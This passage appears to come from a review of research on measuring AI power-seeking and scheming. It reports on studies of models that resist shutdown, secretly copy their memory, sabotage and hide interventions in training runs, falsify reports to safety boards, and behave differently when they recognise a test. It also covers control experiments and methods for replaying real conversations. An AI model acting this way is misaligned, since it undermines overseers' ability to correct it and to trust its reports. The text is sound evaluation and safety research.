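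Sehwag and colleagues also found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's inclination to misbehave, as measured by its score, and its general ability, as measured by users' preferences.

### How newer models do

All these rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the blackmail rates have since fallen sharply. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests.

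A score of zero is weaker evidence of good behaviour for some of these models, because Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on tens of thousands of invented dilemmas much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that this kind of training can improve a model's score without preventing misbehaviour elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. They got better results by training on conversations in which the model advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. This reduced misbehaviour in the staged scenarios by as much, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and carried over better to other tests.

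Haiku 4.5 also often wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic therefore left the full results out of its system card, a document developers publish about a new model. In a passage Willison (2025) quotes, the company says it doesn't trust the tests to be "representative of behavior in the real extreme situations" they imitate.

More recently, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to incidents during hacking tests, not to a worse score in a staged scenario. A commentary on the card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5 on automated alignment tests. The model also showed signs of misalignment when trying to finish tasks, such as working around safety classifiers (programs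 that screen for dangerous content).

Researchers have meanwhile written new scenarios that newer models fail. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times, using one AI model to simulate the people and computer systems around it and another to judge the result. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company whose team plans to remove another model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent has objected, but the project's leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run 19 times out of 20, and in 11 of these it hid what it had done. In one transcript, it swapped a data file so that the procedure had no effect, then reported success. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention, once. The other ten sometimes blocked or changed the run without permission, but they told the team.

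In another scenario, Gemini had clear instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator asked it to wind up its work, Gemini copied its memory files to a public blog. The operator told it to remove the copy, and it secretly made another elsewhere. Conflicting instructions are a weaker explanation here than in Palisade's test, because Gemini had no unfinished task that depended on its memory and it tried to hide the second copy. This is one of the clearest examples of a model acting to keep something its task did not require, though it is a single transcript.

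Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they were looking for failures and repeatedly revised their scenarios while testing particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models may look better than they are because nobody searched for the scenarios in which they would fail. The samples were also small. A model that never hid an intervention in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16 per cent.

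### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on AI scheming is repeating the mistakes of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Many people took this as proof that she could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herb Terrace had similar hopes for another chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded all of Nim's sessions and analysed them systematically. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim mostly kept signing until he got what he wanted. Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the scheming research.

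Summerfield and colleagues object that researchers rely on anecdotes. One famous anecdote is that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also object that the main studies had appeared as preprints and blog posts without peer review. Both criticisms apply less to newer work. Researchers ran the blackmail and shutdown tests many times on many models, and *PropensityBench* has since appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

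They also criticise the lack of hypotheses and control conditions. Many studies report only that a model sometimes behaves imperfectly, which random error could explain. A study of models that cheated at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, though they might just have been bad moves. In the shutdown tests, adding a control that moved the shutdown to the end of the task changed the interpretation of the whole experiment.

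Summerfield and colleagues also object that nobody has said clearly what would count as scheming. If a model is told to solve every problem and also to shut down, it has to break one of those instructions. They compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. The model may waver, but nobody would be alarmed. They suspect that much of the alarm over the published studies comes from the menacing cover story. They point out that the blackmail scenario blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. This is probably their most serious criticism, because more runs and better statistics would not resolve it.

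The last criticism is that researchers describe models as if they had one stable character, writing that they "pretend" or are "willing" to do harm. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster or a dictator convincingly, even when improvising. Betraying friends on stage does not show that an actor wants to betray them, or help predict what the actor will do off stage.

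### Replies to the critics

Defenders of these tests can reply that one clear case is enough to show that something is possible. The researchers who reported that a model had traded on inside information and then lied about it called their result an existence proof, and made no claim about how often this would happen. Summerfield and colleagues respond that when a tennis player wrongly calls a ball out, that single call doesn't show whether the player cheated or made a mistake. This is a good objection to relying on a single transcript, but a model that resorts to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs can hardly be making a mistake. Even that rate doesn't show whether the model would do the same in a different scenario.

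A second reply is that even very rare situations will arise many times when people use models on a huge scale, as in the earlier example of the model that tries to copy itself. Real events can also resemble the scenarios. Lynch and colleagues mention an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer to make him change his mind after he rejected its code. But this reply holds only if the model behaves in real cases as it did in the staged one. Real agents can usually object, ask somebody or wait, whereas the blackmail scenario was designed to make those options useless.

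The actor analogy also has a weakness, because an actor's threats on stage are harmless. According to The Next Web, an AI that is only playing an evil AI can do the same damage as an evil one. If the accounts agent sends a threatening email because the situation resembles a film, the employee who receives it is no better off. Unlike an actor, an agent may also have no reliable way to tell a story from a real job. The explanation that Kutasov and colleagues give for Claude 4 supports both the analogy and this objection, because the model was in a sense playing a part but might have played it with real emails too.

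Role-play and a desire to survive predict different behavior. A model that wants to survive should resist replacement in many settings and by many methods, whereas a model that follows the conventions of a genre should misbehave when the setting resembles that genre and behave well in an ordinary office. The two explanations call for different remedies, and a single rate of misbehavior isn't enough to determine which one is correct.

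Summerfield and colleagues also consider the argument that scheming would be so harmful that people should accept weaker evidence for it. They reject this argument because letting the stakes influence how people interpret evidence invites confirmation bias. A developer can accept their point and still take easy precautions, such as restricting a model's access to private emails.

### What a high rate in one scenario supports

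A blackmail rate of 96 per cent is strong evidence of how the model behaves in that scenario. It shows that the model's safety training does not prevent blackmail in every situation. Other situations with the features that caused the blackmail are likely to be dangerous too, but one scenario is not enough to identify those features. If the threat of replacement was the cause, a firm should be careful about letting any agent read plans for its successor, but most firms have little to fear if the cause was the melodramatic plot.

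How researchers arrive at a scenario also affects what its result shows. Suppose that only 1 in 20 drafts would produce a high rate of power-seeking in a given model. A team that writes 50 drafts then has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. If the team publishes only that one, the result shows that the model can behave this way, which is useful to a developer who wants to fix the behaviour, but it is a poor estimate of how the model behaves in similar situations. Averaging over many scenarios, as *PropensityBench* does, avoids much of this problem, but its scenarios all share one basic plot, in which a safe tool is broken and a forbidden one works.

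High rates are even weaker evidence of long-term power-seeking. A model that uses blackmail to avoid replacement has acted to keep running, but the scenario normally ends before showing what it would do with the extra time. A tester could let the story continue after the executive gives in. Going back to sorting the company's email would suggest that the model had reacted to one threat, while copying its files to other machines and collecting secrets about the executive's colleagues would make the case for a longer-term aim much stronger.

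## Experiments that vary incentives and instructions

A tester can find out which feature of a scenario causes a model to misbehave by changing one feature at a time and measuring how often the model misbehaves. For the accounts agent with the expired login, the tester might write four versions, in which a new login takes a minute, an hour, a day or a week to arrive. If the agent uses the administrator's password more often when the wait is longer, the wait affects its behaviour.

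### Propensity as a disposition

Voudouris and colleagues argue that measuring a propensity requires experiments of this kind. They treat propensities as dispositions, which are properties defined by what something would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would probably break if struck hard enough. An engineer measures how fragile it is by striking glasses of that type with increasing force and recording how often they break. Similarly, a tester measures a propensity to seek power by finding how the probability that a model seeks power changes with the incentives.

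They write the probability that a model performs an act in a given situation as p(v | π, θ). Here *v* is the act, such as using the administrator's password, and π stands for the features of the situation that affect whether the model does it, such as the wait for a new login. θ stands for whatever about the model also affects this. The tester keeps the model the same and varies the situation, without needing to know what goes on inside the model.

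A single score can hide how a model's behaviour changes with the situation. The table gives invented rates at which three models use the password.

| Wait for a new login | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minute | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| An hour | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| A day | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| A week | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Worst case | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Models A and B have the same average, and models A and C have the same worst case. A firm whose IT department replies within the hour would have no trouble with A or C, but B would take the password one time in five. If the department took a day to reply, C would be by far the worst choice.

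Voudouris and colleagues compare an average score to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping eight objects into it, including a piece of chocolate and a person's hand, and counting how many react. If five react, the tea scores 62.5 per cent. Hotter tea would tend to get a higher score, but the score also depends on which objects happened to be available. A worst-case score comes from searching for prompts that make a model misbehave, and it covers only the few situations the searchers thought of.

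Their criticism doesn't make averages useless, because an average over a firm's own mix of situations still estimates prevalence.

They also hope that testers can measure behaviour in safe situations and extrapolate to dangerous ones, as engineers estimate a material's strength without testing it to destruction. Extrapolating requires a good theory of which features of a situation matter, and they accept that no mature theory exists for AI. Without one, a tester who had tried model A with waits of up to a day would have predicted no trouble after a week.

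### How *Propensity Inference* worked

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute that tested 23 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 11 invented environments. The researchers varied 12 factors and collected 628,653 samples.

The researchers studied unsanctioned behaviour, meaning autonomous action that breaks norms or goes against what the people in charge intend. In one environment, the model sorts workplace messages and decides which ones a busy chief executive will see. One message recommends discontinuing the model, and suppressing it counts as unsanctioned. Suppressing it would also be power-seeking, because the model would be using its position to avoid being switched off. In another environment, the model reviews security alerts, one of which reports that an AI tried to copy itself out of the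 company. Some other environments have less to do with power. An AI judge classified each run using a description the researchers had written for that environment.

The researchers called six of the factors strategic because they affect what a model with goals could gain by misbehaving, so instrumental convergence suggests they should matter. The other six were for comparison.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
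|---|---|
| Whether the model's instructions give it a goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour |
| Whether the people around it have conflicting goals | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Whether anyone plans to replace or restrict it | Instructions on how to reason about the task |
| Whether people will review its actions | The amount of irrelevant material |
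| Whether the unsanctioned act would work | The date on which the story takes place |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | The label that marks off its reasoning |

The researchers acknowledge that the division between incentives and instructions is a judgement call. An order not to use the administrator's password could also be an incentive if training has made the model reluctant to disobey.

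For each run, a program set each factor randomly and independently of the others. Runs with and without a threat to the model were therefore similar on average in every other respect, so a clear difference in behaviour between them could be attributed to the threat. The researchers left a few factors out of environments where those factors did not fit.

They also pre-registered the study, publishing their questions and planned analysis in advance. This makes it harder for researchers to choose whichever analysis gives the most striking answer. They list their departures from the plan, such as leaving out three models that cost too much to run. The random settings and the published plan largely answer the complaint by Summerfield and colleagues that research on scheming lacks hypotheses and controls.

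Järviniemi and colleagues give two arguments for studying how the rate of a behavior changes with a model's incentives, instead of the rate itself. If a researcher keeps rewriting a prompt until a model resists shutdown, the result may show only that a carefully written prompt can get models to do almost anything. The evidence for self-preservation is stronger if the model interferes with people's plans more often when those plans threaten it. A lower rate in a newer model can also mislead. The new model might have stopped disabling shutdown scripts because training taught it to leave existing processes alone, and it might still resist a threat that took some other form.

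### Reading an odds ratio

The researchers analysed the results with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors affect the chance of an event. In this case the equation is:

log odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The baseline *b* depends on the model and the environment, and each *c* is the contribution of one factor at its current setting. Adding to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds, so changing a setting multiplies them by a fixed number, called the odds ratio.

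Suppose a model suppresses the message in 2 per cent of runs, and adding a goal conflict multiplies the odds of suppression by 1.5 (an odds ratio of 1.5). The odds start at 2/98, or about 0.0204, and rise to 0.0306, a rate of about 3 per cent.

| Rate before the change | After an odds ratio of 1.5 | After an odds ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
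| 90% | 93.1% | 94.7% |

An odds ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a rate about 1.5 times as high only when the behaviour is rare. Odds ratios have the advantage of being much larger for a rise from 1 to 5 per cent than for a rise from 50 to 54 per cent, although both are rises of four percentage points.

The equation assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other settings are, so two factors, each with an odds ratio of 1.5, would together raise a rate of 2 per cent to about 4.4 per cent. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, a threat mattered only when nobody was watching. The researchers checked a few such combinations and found nothing significant. In the few pairs of models and environments where they checked the fit, an equation with extra factors explained, on average, only about half of the variation that a perfect equation could have explained.

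### What changed the models' behaviour

Strategic factors explained about half of the behaviour that the equation could account for, and non-strategic factors explained the rest. The strategic share was between 30 and 70 per cent for most of the 17 models with enough data. According to AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, a different choice of factors might have given a different split. The 50 per cent figure therefore does not measure how much models scheme.

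Four factors had the largest effects on unsanctioned behaviour: giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with people's goals, telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone. AISI estimates odds ratios of around 1.5 for the first two. Where either had a clear effect on a model in a given environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92 per cent of cases.

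Threats to the model had less consistent effects, and human review had even weaker ones. Whether the act would work also made little difference. This is perhaps the most interesting result for theories of power-seeking, because a model that suppresses a message to stay in use should have less reason to do so if the information will get through anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were responding more to prominent parts of the story than to the consequences of their actions. But the models may have missed the relevant details. Several paragraphs might describe a goal conflict, while the only sign that an act would fail might be a calendar entry for a meeting later that day.

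Usefulness mattered more in another experiment. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and Dung (2026) tested whether agents working at a command line would go against instructions in ways that theories of instrumental convergence predict, such as preserving themselves. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when breaking instructions was the only way to complete the task, the largest increase in any condition. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. An agent that can't finish its task within the instructions will discover this as it works, but it could easily overlook a calendar entry. The result also fits task-bound power-seeking. Most models broke instructions in these ways only rarely, and two Gemini models accounted for 66.3 per cent of the cases.

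Järviniemi and colleagues found no overall trend in whether strategic factors mattered more or less in more capable models. They found some evidence that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict, but this came largely from one environment. In that environment, the model drafts emails for a manager, Marcus, who asks it to send a colleague an objection to a large purchase of computer chips. The model's instructions may give it a goal that conflicts with this request. Claude 4.5 models often asked Marcus to confirm before sending anything, which counted as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent.

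When the researchers repeated the analysis without this environment and three others in which the behaviour could be interpreted innocently, the effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models. The apparent trend may therefore reflect when models ask for confirmation more than whether they resist human control. Even the strongest models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are about a year old, so the results don't show how today's best models would respond.

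### Why the researchers avoid the word "misaligned"

Järviniemi and colleagues avoid the term "misaligned behaviour" because it suggests that values that differ from people's cause the model's behaviour. They regard this as one prominent explanation, but their results often allow others, and much of the behaviour was fairly harmless.

Some of their transcripts support this caution. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded that it was in a test and refused to take part. The run counted as unsanctioned because the model never reported the security incident in the scenario. In another environment, models had to check whether copies of themselves had cheated in tests and recommend whether to go ahead with deployment. Many didn't read all the files, so they may have approved deployment out of carelessness rather than to protect a copy.

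Other transcripts are harder to explain innocently. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro dismissed an alert about a copy of itself that had tried and failed to upload its own weights. It then searched the computer for the weights, which nobody had suggested, and began writing its values and memories to a file as a "testament". This looks much more like an attempt to persist after the task ends. But the case is rare, the researchers selected it because it surprised them, and they did not investigate what the model would have done if it had found the weights.

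AISI goes a little further than the paper, describing the results as support for the claim that earlier examples of bad behaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment in those situations. The experiment shows that models respond to goals and conflicts roughly as a model with its own goals would. But a model that follows instructions could also respond this way, since the goal came from its instructions. AISI also says that a conflict may merely draw the model's attention to the chance to delete a message.

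### Circular analysis

When the researchers first ran their environments, they typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour. An experiment can't show what makes a behaviour more common if the behaviour never happens, so they revised the environments until it did. Some environments needed only a couple of changes, while others took around a dozen attempts or a substantial rewrite.

Researchers risk circular analysis when they use a result to choose their test and then treat the same result as a finding. Suppose a model suppresses a message in 5 per cent of runs, whether or not anyone threatens to replace the model. A tester writes 20 versions of a scenario with a threat and runs each 20 times. There is about a 79 per cent chance that at least one version will show a rate of 15 per cent or more by luck. If the tester removes the threat from that version and runs it again, the rate will probably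 fall back towards 5 per cent. The threat will appear to have tripled the rate, although it had no effect.

The tester could avoid this mistake by running the chosen version again before deleting the threat. But even thousands of runs would not rule out that the chosen version works because of some accident of its wording, which deleting the threat could disturb. An unrelated edit, such as changing the company's name, might lower the rate just as much.

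While rewriting an environment, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each change on randomly chosen models and random combinations of the 12 factors, not only on the combination most likely to produce unsanctioned behaviour. A rewrite therefore had to increase such behaviour on average across versions with and without a threat, which should make the later comparison between those versions fairer.

These precautions don't remove the problem entirely. The researchers deliberately made some settings more common, with a goal conflict in 75 per cent of runs and a threat of replacement in half. This gave them more feedback on how their rewrites worked in those conditions, which could exaggerate the effects of conflicts and threats. They don't consider this bias a major limitation. A more serious limitation is that they rebuilt the final environments to produce bad behaviour, and it is unclear whether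 the same factors have the same effects in ordinary offices. The 11 environments also came from only six basic scenarios, so the large number of runs is much weaker evidence about new situations than it might appear.

### Power-seeking in ordinary computer work

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) applied a similar design to power-seeking itself, using more ordinary tasks. Agents looked after a Linux computer and completed ten jobs in a row. One job was to create a user who could read the system's logs but not change them. An agent that also gave itself permanent administrator rights would be seeking power, because the job didn't require those rights.

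The researchers varied whether the agent learned that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the automatic tests, and whether it learned that people would review its work for shortcuts. Seven models completed 2,800 tasks in all, divided equally among the four combinations. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks, and people who checked these agreed in 40 cases. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

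The threat did not increase power-seeking. Before correction, the judge flagged 7 tasks (1 per cent) when there was only a threat and 14 (2 per cent) when there was neither a threat nor a warning about review, a difference that could easily be chance. Task length seemed to matter more. Agents sought power in 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer, although unnecessary actions themselves make a task longer.

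Azarm and colleagues tested whether the judge could recognise power-seeking by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to keep going when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, which shows that it catches blatant cases, but it might still miss subtle ones.

The low rates also depend on what the researchers counted. They told the judge not to flag unnecessary use of administrator commands where this was standard practice, and they counted refusals to stop separately. During the runs, agents received a security alert, with a valid code, that told them to abandon the task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, usually calling them an attempt to trick it. Ignoring an authorised order to stop could count as power-seeking under the definition used here. But the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages, and an attacker could easily disable an agent that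 obeyed every such message. Gemini's rate, however, may be too high, because the model often started the next job on the list without being asked, apparently out of confusion.

### Predicting behaviour on new tasks

Measuring a model's propensity would be more useful if the result helped predict what the model does outside the test. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* examined this with 12 models, most of them from six openly available families. It covered four propensities, none of them power-seeking: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond the model's knowledge.

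The researchers used system prompts to push each model towards one end or the other of each scale, at seven levels from −3 to +3. They then gave it about 250 multiple-choice questions easy enough that only a bias should cause mistakes. For example, a model might have to choose the pot with more money. A slight preference for red could make it choose a red pot with $100 over a blue one with $101, but only a strong preference would make it choose red if the blue pot held $200. The mistakes therefore indicate how strong the bias is, and for most models and propensities the measured bias closely followed the level in the prompt.

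The prediction test used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, from two other sets. The researchers trained a statistical program to predict whether a model would respond correctly, using ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities. They then added ratings of how much a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge would affect the result.

The program's score was how often it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Adding the ratings for this propensity raised the average score by slightly less than 0.02, for example from 0.673 to 0.689 for models with a neutral prompt. In a further test on six existing benchmarks, the program was trained on five and made predictions about the sixth. Adding ratings for three propensities raised its score by 0.019 on average, with gains for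 10 of the 12 models. When the training data included questions from all six benchmarks, the ratings produced no clear gain.

These improvements are small but real. They are weaker evidence than one might expect that a propensity measured on one benchmark predicts behaviour on another. The program used ratings of the questions, so the experiment mostly shows that knowing which tendencies a question is sensitive to helps with prediction. The program also predicted correct answers to exam-like questions, which is very different from predicting whether an agent will take a password.

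A similar test for power-seeking may now be possible. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) published scales and test questions for 28 propensities, including a need for power and a tendency to value it. They have not yet used these materials to measure any AI system. They checked whether an AI rater would assign each question roughly the level that another AI had intended when writing it, and 83.2 per cent of ratings were within one level at both ends of the scale. This shows that the materials are fairly consistent, but not that they measure a tendency that affects what models do.

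Both scales also come from human psychology and measure desire for influence, status or control. An agent that takes a password only to finish its invoices might score low on both.

### From effects in tests to rates in use

Experiments that vary one factor at a time give much better evidence about causes than a single staged scenario. Firms can also act on the results. For example, telling an agent to consult someone when it is unsure reduced unsanctioned behaviour in tests. This instruction is easy to add and may well help in deployment too.

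But an odds ratio doesn't show how often the behaviour happens. Suppose a goal conflict multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 1.5 in real offices as well as in tests. The rate could then rise from 2 to about 3 in every 100,000 sessions, or from 2 to about 3 in every 100. To know which, the firm needs the baseline *b* for its own work, and Järviniemi and colleagues could estimate *b* only for environments that they had rebuilt to produce misbehaviour.

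For the same reason, the overall total can't be read as a general rate of unsanctioned behaviour. The judge classified 132,669 of the 628,653 runs, or 21 per cent, as unsanctioned, but the researchers had made conflicts, threats and encouragement to act independently unusually common, and they ran some models and environments far more often than others. In the environment where the model could hide a message recommending its own discontinuation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 25 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.1 in 22 per cent, while seven of OpenAI's nine models never did.

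A firm would also need to know how often each condition arises in deployment, as in the earlier formula for applying test results to real use. If 1 session in 100 involves a goal conflict, an odds ratio of 1.5 raises the total number of rare incidents by about 0.5%.

The firm's safeguards can also block a behavior without removing the agent's propensity for it. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a fragile glass is still fragile inside a protective box. If the accounts agent can use a new login only after a person approves it, the agent may keep its propensity to take passwords even though the whole system hardly ever gains access that way. Testing the agent alone would then overstate how often it gains access, while testing the whole system would provide little evidence of what the agent might do if the firm removed the approval step.

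## Test recognition and the replay of real conversations

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, or its tendency to say so in its reasoning. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the rates testers measure will not match those in real work. Testers have tried to measure this problem by changing what models believe about their situation. OpenAI has also tried to avoid it by building tests from real conversations.

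### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Suppose a tester puts the accounts agent through the scenario with the expired login. If the agent is shown the transcript afterwards and asked whether it came from a test, it might correctly answer yes. During the run, it might also write in its reasoning that the office looks staged. And for that reason it might avoid using the administrator's password, which it would have used in a real office.

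An agent may be able to recognise a test if asked, but never consider whether it is in one while it works. It may notice that it is being tested without writing this down, or write it down and then do what it would have done anyway. Recognising a test makes the result misleading only if it changes the agent's behaviour.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six openly available models represent internally with what they write. They built a probe, a formula that reads a model's internal activity, from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In every model, the probe distinguished test questions from real chats better than chance. But when another AI read the models' answers to an honesty test, it found no sign that they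 were aware of being tested in at least 93.9 per cent of the answers. The probe and the AI reader also picked out different questions, with a correlation below 0.19, and for most of the models a random formula did as well as the probe.

A probe of this kind may partly detect style, because test questions don't read like ordinary chats. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. On a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect sorting earns 1, the best model scored 0.714 and people scored 0.819. On a second set of prompts, where some real requests were formatted like a benchmark and some test questions looked casual, several of the better models fell to about chance. Gemma 2 9B, for example, dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. These models had apparently learned what tests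 look like and could easily mistake an oddly formatted real job for one. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports a similar error in an earlier study, where models guessed "test" too often.

Stronger models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Fortune, 2025). Its successor, Sonnet 5, voices such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models, and its internal activity seems largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic nevertheless found "only modest behavioral effects". A model may also recognize a test without saying so, as Anthropic reports Mythos 5 sometimes does.

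### Why the error can run either way

People often compare a model that recognises a test to a driver who slows down for a speed camera. If the comparison holds, tests understate misbehaviour, and a bad result is a lower limit on how badly the model behaves in deployment.

Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* found a different pattern in Gemini across three sets of staged tests: 40 workplace dilemmas, a number-guessing game that the model could win by opening the file with the answer, and a version of the blackmail scenario. An AI judge read Gemini's full reasoning and picked out the runs where the model clearly regarded its situation as contrived. Gemini behaved unethically in these runs almost as often as it did overall.

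Its behaviour depended on what kind of contrived situation it thought it was in. It avoided unethical acts when it suspected a trap, committed fewer when it thought the situation was an ethics test, and committed more when it thought the situation was a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. In one run of the blackmail scenario, it reasoned that the affair, the deadline and the unreachable chief executive were "a classic puzzle setup" whose solution was blackmail.

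These are correlations, and the researchers say they have no direct evidence of cause. Some runs fit neither pattern. In one, Gemini called its situation an ethics test and then falsified the data anyway.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the accounts agent uses the password in 20 per cent of runs it believes are real, 2 per cent of those it believes are safety tests, and 60 per cent of those it believes are hacking puzzles. If it takes half the test runs for safety tests and the rest for real work, the tester will measure a rate of 11 per cent. If it takes half for puzzles instead, the tester will measure 40 per cent. The rate in real use is 20 per cent in both cases, so a tester who didn't know what the agent believed couldn't tell whether to adjust the result up or down.

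A model can also mistake real work for a game, which is more dangerous than the reverse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 measures how often a model does serious harm after concluding that its situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In some transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test, never said so, and behaved well. In others, it thought the environment was fake, saw an opening to take an unauthorised action, and took it. Most of these transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

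### Experiments that change what a model believes

In Anthropic's blackmail study, the researchers could only compare runs the model called real with those it called a test. An experimenter can do better by changing only whether the model believes the situation is real.

The easiest way is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of whether models' own values bias their answers, reran one experiment with a sentence at the start of each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. In almost all the models, the reasoning showed more awareness of being tested, and bias fell greatly. The study takes this as evidence that the models had not already been treating the prompts as tests, because if they had, the sentence would have made no difference. That seems reasonable, but the sentence could also have strengthened a faint suspicion they already had,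 or prompted them to be careful.

Results from Nayan and colleagues suggest that carefulness is part of the explanation. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without an added sentence. The models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, 13.2 per cent when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 per cent when told that the situation was real. If models were simply behaving better in tests, these two sentences should have had opposite effects. Calling the situation hypothetical sometimes raised compliance substantially, by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B. But for most combinations of model and wording, the added sentence made no significant difference.

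Researchers can also leave the prompt unchanged and alter the model's internal activity, which is called steering. They find a pattern in that activity that distinguishes tests from real use, then add or subtract it while the model runs. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* steered several open models and found that awareness of being tested significantly affected whether they complied with harmful requests. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested sometimes increased misaligned responses. This fits Anthropic's later experiment with the blackmail scenario.

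The result most directly relevant to power-seeking comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic described in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic suppressed patterns connected with awareness of tests and monitoring. The model then cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. This is some reason to think that the model's behaviour in power-seeking tests did not depend mainly on recognising that it was being tested.

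The evidence would be weaker if the steering left the model partly aware that it was being tested. Steering can also change more than the model's belief about whether it is in a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* trained a model to behave differently in tests, then split the pattern that distinguishes tests from real use into two parts, one for recognising the situation and one for choosing an action. Suppressing both together may change what the model does without changing what it believes.

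OpenAI studied a broader habit that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about graders or oversight that are not part of the story it was given. In one test, the model fills in a private survey that will determine what it can do in a later deployment. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. The tester checks whether the model falsifies the copy. OpenAI followed a version of its o3 model through training meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. The model reasoned more and more about hidden checks, but its rate of misbehavior was high throughout and about the same at the end as at the start.

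How much a model reasons about being evaluated also depends on its incentives, so this reasoning is a poor measure of whether the model believes it is being evaluated. In one version of another OpenAI test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, and in the other it learned that a low score would. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly on purpose.

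### How OpenAI replays real conversations

If models can recognise invented situations, testers can use real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this before it releases a model:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
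2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automatic audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. An AI grader with fixed instructions checks each reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share that it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Unlike staged scenarios, the random sample can show roughly how common each kind of situation is in real use. If 1 session in 10,000 contained an expired login and a visible password, about 1 replay in 10,000 will contain them too.

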